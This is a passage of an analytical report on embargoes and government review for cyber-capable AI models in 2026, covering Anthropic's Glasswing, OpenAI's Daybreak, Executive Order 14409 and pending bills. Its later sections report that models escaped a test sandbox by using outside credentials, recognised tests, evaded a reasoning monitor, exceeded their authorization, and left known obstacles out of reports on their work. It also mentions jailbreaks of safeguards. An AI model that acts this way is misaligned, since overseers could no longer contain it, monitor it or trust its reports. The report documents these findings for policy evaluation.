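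Even a published patch may take a long time to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, and showed how an attacker could use it to convincingly imitate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device stays exposed until its software includes the new version. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be certain from its count of patches how widely users have installed them.

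Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noted in June that Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories while its dashboard had listed only 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks.

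Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. The ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries by November. It proves that Anthropic had written down a finding by a certain date, but outsiders can't tell whether an undisclosed finding is real or serious.

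### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has used access tiers from an earlier stage. With GPT-5.5, it gave ordinary users standard safeguards and verified defenders more finely tuned ones, and let a smaller group preview a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, under stronger identity checks.

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganised Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue users get general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for work like reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised security testing and for proving that an exploit works. Red users get models trained specially for cyber work, which refuse fewer risky requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)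 reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

OpenAI released its newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. An early user's model that strayed outside those limits could attack a stranger by mistake. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, in one test without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI also limits high-risk Red tools to network addresses approved in advance, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use them.

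Before GPT-6 Cyber's release, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla had already repaired hundreds of flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. A Firefox engineer, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said that several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. A defender-first window for one model therefore does not find every serious flaw, and software makers may need another window each time a much better model appears.

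It is less clear how many of these flaws still need fixing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying another outlet, says the owners have patched everything. But Help Net Security reports fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and CNA reports only that Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The more cautious accounts seem safer to rely on.

The 304 critical flaws found in Linux came with proposed patches. This saves the maintainers some work, but they still have to check that each patch fixes the flaw without breaking something else. Companies that build products on Linux then have to pass the fix on to their own users. It is unknown how many of the patches have been installed.

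The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million. If that covered all 948 exploits that the model helped develop, each cost about $1,270, which a criminal group with the same model could also afford.

In one earlier case, a patch may have arrived before somebody could use the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate working attacks. Five of the six entrants targeting Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that some had planned to use the same flaw, though they may have withdrawn for other reasons.

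### Who gains and who has to wait

Restricting a model to selected defenders gives them a commercial advantage. This is a bigger problem for Mythos Preview than for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model with the highest scores so far on a range of programming tests, so a partner could also use it to build products faster than rivals who have to wait. Anthropic can reply that the largest software makers protect the most people when they patch, and that Glasswing's purpose is defensive, but this is convincing only if somebody checks what the partners do with the model. A narrower model, trained or restricted to do only security work, would give partners a smaller unfair advantage.

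Maintainers of small open-source projects have the opposite problem. They receive reports from better-equipped organisations but may lack the time to act on them. Anthropic set aside $100 million for use of the model, 25 times what it donated to open-source security. It has since begun working with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort and process bug reports.

OpenAI has offered more money, though also mainly as access. It is committing $1 billion in subsidised use of Daybreak over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Its June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), shifted the programme's emphasis from finding flaws to repairing them. SiliconANGLE reports that the security company Trail of Bits put its whole research organisation to work across 19 projects as part of the same effort. Skilled outsiders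 who write and test patches probably help an overworked volunteer maintainer more than access to Daybreak does.

Defenders can also be put in too low a tier. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers consider Daybreak Blue too limited, because attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI could move more researchers to Red, but the vetting would take longer and more people would have the most dangerous access.

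Foreign defenders depend on decisions made in the United States. All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are American. Their patches also protect customers abroad, but they don't cover software that only one country's hospitals or tax office uses. The June expansion narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Governments can widen it again, as happened with a later model, Mythos 5. After the US government suspended access, Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

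It is also hard to judge whether the choices were fair. The figure of 100 million people explains why Anthropic wanted most of its new partners, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it what to improve. A developer could publish its minimum security standard, the kinds of software it prioritises and a way to appeal, even if it worries that detailed criteria would help impostors write convincing applications. It could still keep its methods for detecting fraud secret. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects. That body could also choose the early users, so developers wouldn't have to decide which of their customers and competitors to favour.

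### The risk of a leak

Each additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use the model during the embargo, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. Glasswing had roughly 50 organisations before June and 200 after. If better security cut each organisation's risk to 0.1%, the chance for 200 would fall to 18%. The 0.5% and 0.1% figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a developer should raise its security requirements before admitting more organisations.

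The damage from a leak depends on what is taken. Early users normally reach the model on the developer's servers, so a thief who steals a login can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account. Stolen weights would be far worse, but early users of a hosted model don't have them. Someone could also, more slowly, use an approved account to collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to copy its models this way.

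A thief may not need the model if its findings can be stolen instead. Anthropic, its outside reviewers and the maintainers together hold descriptions of thousands of unpatched flaws, many of which an attacker could use immediately. Early users have similar lists for their own products. A developer's security requirements should therefore cover the findings as well as the accounts, and early users should share each report only with the people who need it to fix the flaw.

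Anthropic's May and June updates do not mention any unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. This is weak reassurance, because Anthropic did not promise in either update to disclose such cases, and a careful intruder's requests could look like a partner's own security tests. Developers could make the risk easier to judge by publishing how many accounts they have suspended and how many intrusions they have confirmed, and by agreeing in advance to tell the other early users about a serious leak. Those users need to know which repairs to finish first if attackers may already have the model.

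## Government review and its deadlines

Governments increasingly want a say in when developers release a model and who gets it first. They can ask for a written report on the model, access for their own testers, or a role in choosing early users. Some also claim the power to delay a release or take a model offline afterwards.

How much government review changes an embargo depends on what triggers the review, how long it may take, who decides, what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline, and what the public learns. The rule for missed deadlines is easy to overlook. If the developer may release its model once the deadline passes, an understaffed agency in effect approves any model it doesn't review in time. If the developer must wait for a decision, the agency can keep a model contained indefinitely after a 30-day review was due to end, without ever refusing its release.

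### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the US order on 2 June 2026. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models are "covered frontier models". The NSA carries out electronic spying and protects secret government networks. Its director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House, and relies on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might escape review.

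The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not from public release, as news reports often describe it. This leaves room for a defender-first window, when partners have the model before the public does, but the order doesn't set the window's length. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the partners get it on 31 March. If the partners need 60 days to repair their software, the public gets the model on 30 May, 90 days after the government did. The developer could also give the partners only two days. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the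 order doesn't define "other trusted partners" either.

An earlier draft set a longer period, with developers giving the government access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had objected to the longer period on similar grounds. The cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks, because the 90 days ran until wider release, while the 30 days end when the partners get access. In the example above, the public would wait 90 days under either version.

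The order has no rule for a late review. A developer sets its own planned release date and takes part voluntarily, so formally it can release the model on that date even if the review is unfinished. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials took 40 days.

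The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. This could relieve the maintainers whom Project Glasswing's reports overloaded, but the White House has not named the companies taking part. The clearinghouse also seems to depend on legal protections for companies that share information about flaws. Congress let those protections lapse for about six weeks in late 2025 and then extended them temporarily, twice.

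### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its separate export-control authority to send Anthropic a directive restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive led to the suspension of both models worldwide. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued the government for its review rules, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the directive. According to the complaint, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

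Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mills says Commerce acted because researchers had found ways round the models' safeguards. This explanation comes from a minor news site and deserves some caution. If it is right, the government learned only after release about a weakness of the kind that jailbreak tests look for.

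Export licences mostly concern foreign customers, but US rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. That may be why Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, since it probably could not have sorted its users by nationality in ninety minutes.

Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The government has not published their names or its criteria for choosing them. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the shutdown ended the next day.

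Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued. Commerce stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", leaving open the possibility of using the power again. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes that customers such as universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier, with no defined way to get it back.

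The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it was closer to indefinite containment than to an embargo because it had no published end date or condition for lifting it. A developer that releases a model after a careful embargo could face the same kind of suspension.

### GPT-5.6's restricted preview

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 approved partners from 26 June to 9 July, before general release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve customers one at a time during this rollout. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit distribution to partners the government had vetted. It makes the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but has not confirmed.

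The preview began five weeks before the agencies finished their framework. De Mooy concludes from the episode that nobody had defined when the time limit starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires. By early August, she counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models but found no published criteria for joining them.

Thirteen days is also a short defender-first window. Under the assumptions used for Z.ai's two-week window, defenders would have about an 18% chance of finishing a typical repair first. The preview may have been more useful for checking the model than for repairing other people's software.

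### A framework kept secret

The agencies met their deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that three AI companies had commented on a draft. On 3 August, an unnamed official confirmed that the document was complete but would not describe it, and reportedly added that the government had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details.

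People briefed at those meetings described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part in the review instead of a single office. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which would avoid some of the problems testers have had with earlier versions.

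The framework excludes open models and reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict them once they are public. Nobody can recall published weights, so the framework omits the kind of release for which prior review matters most. This may change, as the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Protect Democracy tried to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It wrote to four agencies on 7 August. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and had received 132 pages by the middle of the month, but in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been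 partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important records, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list of what it withheld:

- A seven-page document, dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
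- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that identify trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release.

Companies submit confidential lists of customers, and officials reply with the names they have cleared for access. The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's preview began, so the government was clearing customers well before it had a finished framework.

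The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's reasons included national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. The national security exemption applies to classified information, so officials now appear to treat as classified a document that one of them called unclassified in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

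Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell which models the government has reviewed unless one of them discloses it. Altman, though, said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

### Bills before Congress

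By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a compulsory embargo. Some reports date the bill to 18 September, when Gottheimer announced it.

According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be broader than the classified cyber tests in the executive order.

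The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Sixty days include about 43 working days, close to the 45 in the earlier illustration of a full cycle of testing and repair. The first 30 days would rarely be enough if the NSA found a serious problem.

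Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, summarise the requirements of the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. More detail is available on the June draft from which the Act grew. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that draft would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at deployment, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody was in imminent danger. It would also have required outside audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft did not give any official the power to hold a model back.

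Trahan is now revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people more than federal law does.

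Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any such imminent risk to Commerce.

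A rule like this would presumably have prevented the directive of 12 June, which took effect in ninety minutes without a judge's involvement. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a limit, but involving a judge would force the government to state its evidence and would let the developer respond. The drawback is the rule's high threshold, because officials might suspect that a new model was dangerous but be unable to show a specific near-term risk until somebody had used it.

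The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system after a serious incident. It covers only expensive systems already offered to others and earning large revenues, so it would probably not apply to a model under embargo. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction.

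All these bills will have to start again if they do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

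### State and European law

State laws already apply to frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its deployment, but does not need anyone's approval. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach.

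The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign its Code of Practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. The Act doesn't require the office's approval before release.

The table compares these schemes. For the FRONTIER Act, the entry on publication comes from its June forerunner.

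| Scheme | Trigger | Clock | Who decides on release | If the reviewer is late | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director finds that a model is covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | The developer, formally | No rule | Nothing required |
| Directive of 12 June | Reportedly, safeguards that people could bypass | None published; 19 days in practice | Commerce | Suspension continues | No criteria |
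| GPT-5.6 preview | Government request | None published; 13 days in practice | OpenAI, with officials approving customers | No published rule | No criteria |
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer, after following NSA recommendations | Developer may deploy | No publication duty reported |
| FRONTIER Act | New frontier model | None | Developer | No approval needed | Safety framework and model report |
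| Anthropic's draft | Severe near-term risk | None | A judge can halt release at Commerce's request | Release goes ahead unless a judge stops it | Safety plans and model reports |
| California and New York | New frontier model | None | Developer | No approval needed | Safety framework and model report |
| EU | Highly capable general-purpose model | None | Developer | No approval needed | Most details go to the AI Office |

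Only the American AI Security Act both requires a wait and specifies what happens if the review is late. Most of the others let either the developer decide the timing or officials decide it with no published limit.

The triggers also differ in how predictable they are. De Mooy notes that the June draft used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, while the EU uses 10^25. A developer can calculate its model's total before training starts. But later training can make a model much more capable without using enough computing power to reach the threshold, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less. A classified cyber test measures the danger more directly, but developers can't be sure beforehand whether their models will need review. De Mooy would use a public threshold to decide which models need a closer look, then test those models for dangerous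 abilities.

### Whether review should be compulsory

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight. A company in a close race can skip a voluntary review just when its newest model most needs one. He accepts that outside testing organisations can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter because a reviewer who knows what foreign intelligence services can already do can better judge how much a new model would add.

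The secrecy of the current framework strengthens his case. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer to join the framework because they know too little about it.

Events in June also showed that officials can exert a lot of pressure without a compulsory scheme. De Mooy suspects that AI companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of AI regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". A statute could at least limit that power. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, but would require a maximum period, release by default when it expires, written reasons for each decision, and an appeal to a different authority. If the government wanted a longer restriction, it would have to name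 the law that allowed it.

Critics from several political camps object to the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argues in The Daily Signal that there may be reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. Publishing the deadline, the possible outcomes and the right of appeal would give attackers no information about a model.

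Semafor has also published a more relaxed view, that the framework contains little worth hiding because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, its practical purpose is to give the government a head start, including for offensive cyber operations. That should worry defenders, because an agency that breaks into foreign systems has a reason to keep a newly found flaw secret instead of reporting it. The executive order calls for limits on how the government may use the models, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether those limits forbid withholding flaws.

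Letting officials approve customers also creates a risk of favouritism. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress. It accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. The withheld messages confirm that officials clear partners by name, but they don't show that anyone did so unfairly. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, and an appeal would let a rejected hospital or software maker challenge the decision.

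Large developers may also gain from the arrangement. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Smaller companies can't prepare for tests they know nothing about. Compulsory review could increase this advantage if every developer had to pay for secure facilities and specialist staff, or reduce it if the law published the same requirements for everyone and covered only the most capable models.

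Compulsory review would also require many more skilled testers. Suppose four companies each submitted a new or substantially modified model every two months. The NSA would receive 24 models a year. If each review took 30 days, about two would be under way at any time, or four if the NSA always used the extension. Each review would need testers who can examine cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, and most of them could earn more at the companies whose models they review. If the NSA fell behind, the American AI Security Act would let developers release their models without a finished review. The deadline prevents endless delays for companies, but it also means that the public's safety depends on how many testers Congress funds.

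## Ending the embargo

The developer eventually has to end or extend the embargo, whether or not a government has reviewed the model. It has several options, and each needs different evidence. The developer can release the model to everyone with safeguards, give the public a restricted version and approved users a fuller one, publish the weights, set a new date, or cancel the release.

### General release with safeguards

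A developer relies on its safeguards as soon as it opens a dangerous model to everyone. Before then, it needs results from serious attempts to break those safeguards in the version the public will get. It also needs to know how far early users have got in repairing the flaws in their systems, because a safeguard that fails in the first week would let attackers use the model to exploit flaws that haven't been fixed.

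According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of the model's cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI promised general release soon but declined to say when (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying users "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The only condition for release was that OpenAI judged the safeguards adequate, and software makers got almost no notice.

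OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues for releasing Astra largely by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, Astra resisted jailbreaks better, including in long sessions. OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there.

The public version of Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, so a volunteer maintainer who wants Astra to confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it would need special access.

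### One model in two versions

Anthropic made this kind of split explicit by giving the two versions different names. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (9 June 2026), the company offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both versions use the same underlying model. When Fable's safeguards catch a request on a sensitive subject, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The user still gets some help, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would.

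To end the embargo this way, the developer needs the same tests of the public version as for any general release, plus evidence that its safeguards hold, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. Before the June release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to Claims Journal (2026). Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models, reportedly because researchers had found ways around the safeguards. Both reports could be true if the researchers' methods worked for only some requests, so a developer should also look for narrow jailbreaks that unlock the most damaging work.

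Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the cyber and biology safeguards with making Fable available to all users, while organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks high-risk security tasks, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

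Approved users work with fewer safeguards, so the model's own behaviour matters more. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. In most of them, the model could solve the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But both 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

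Splitting the model let Anthropic give programmers and most other customers access before defenders had finished their repairs. Once Fable 5, a model similar to Mythos Preview, was in general use, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders depended on Fable's safeguards.

### Extension and cancellation

If testers find a problem that the developer can repair, it makes sense to extend the embargo. The developer should name the failed test, describe what it is changing, and set a new date based on the time needed for repair and retesting. I know of no clear public example from 2026. OpenAI delayed Astra without announcing a new date, so early users and software companies could not plan for its release.

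Cancellation makes more sense when safeguards can't contain the problem, or when a better successor will be ready before the repair. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, 2026). A classifier that screens for malicious requests does little against these faults, because they can appear while the model is working for an honest user.

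OpenAI had said it needed more time, but it never released GPT-6.1 Astra. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, it instead released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both became available at the same time in ChatGPT Work, the Codex programming tool and the developer API, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The same day, it published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main safety findings:

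- Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they follow instructions and stay within limits.
- They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted what they refuse in response.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.
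- OpenAI strengthened its protections against people who collect a model's answers to train an imitation.

The second finding is awkward because poor reporting to the user was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It doesn't prove that OpenAI released a model with the same fault, since it compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 could be slightly worse than GPT-6 and still much better than GPT-6.1. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would give the most useful evidence of whether the delay achieved its purpose.

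thezvi draws a harsher conclusion from the first finding. Tests become less reliable and the dangers grow as models improve, he argues, so an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground. That seems right as a warning about relying on comparisons with older models, although a steady score can still reflect real work on a more capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

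### How long the public waited

The table shows the time from the first announced access for selected users to general release, not counting earlier access by testers. The Gemini dates come from TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, which gives no exact day for the start of the preview.

| Model in 2026 | First limited access | General release | Days between | Did the restricted model itself reach the public? |
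|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 63 | No; Fable 5 is a successor with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 0 | No; only the version with more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Promised within days | A few | Partly; strongest cyber functions withheld |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None announced | Cancelled | None | No |
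| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | 10 November | About 10 to 20 | Apparently |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | None | No end date | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November, as Fable 5.2 | 0 | No; only the version with more safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No earlier stage reported | 17 November | 0 | Yes, with safeguards |

Since the first Mythos model, developers have moved from limited access to general release within about three weeks or on the same day. They now rely less on holding back whole models and more on withholding particular abilities. This is better for most customers, but it makes a safeguard failure more serious, because millions of people may already have the model when it happens.

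### How an embargo drifts into containment

An embargo can become indefinite containment without any announcement, most simply when it has no end date. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos models, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By June it had built safeguards it considered good enough for Fable 5. For Mythos 5 itself, the company was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users, with no clear timeline.

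In April, wider access was to come once safeguards made it possible, but after June, access to the model without those safeguards depended on whether an organisation qualified. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this change, since a tool that writes exploits on request might never be suitable for anonymous users. But then it would have been clearer to declare Mythos 5 contained and publish the rules for access, so that nobody expected a public release.

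New models can also hide the fact that a temporary embargo is becoming indefinite. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview after 63 days, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 followed within the year. Each new model restarts the discussion of access, so a company never has to decide whether to release the previous one to the public. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their most capable cyber configurations from general release. The products businesses can buy off the shelf are therefore deliberately kept a step behind.

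When no single body is responsible for ending an embargo, those involved can each wait for the other without having to explain why nothing is happening. During GPT-5.6's preview, OpenAI ran the rollout while officials approved customers, so a company hoping for access could not easily tell which of them was responsible for the delay.

To prevent this, the developer could publish three things at the start: the condition for release, the person or committee that decides, and a deadline for the decision. On that date, it would have to release the model, cancel it, or announce a new date with reasons. If it wanted to change the condition, it would publish the old and new versions side by side. The developer would still be free to keep a dangerous model contained, as long as it did so openly.

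Developers can also widen access without a general release. Claude Enterprise customers can run Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside the Cyber Verification Program. The tool gives them the model's findings without unrestricted use of it. Those findings may be most of what many hospitals and small software companies need from a restricted cyber model.

### How an embargo ends too early

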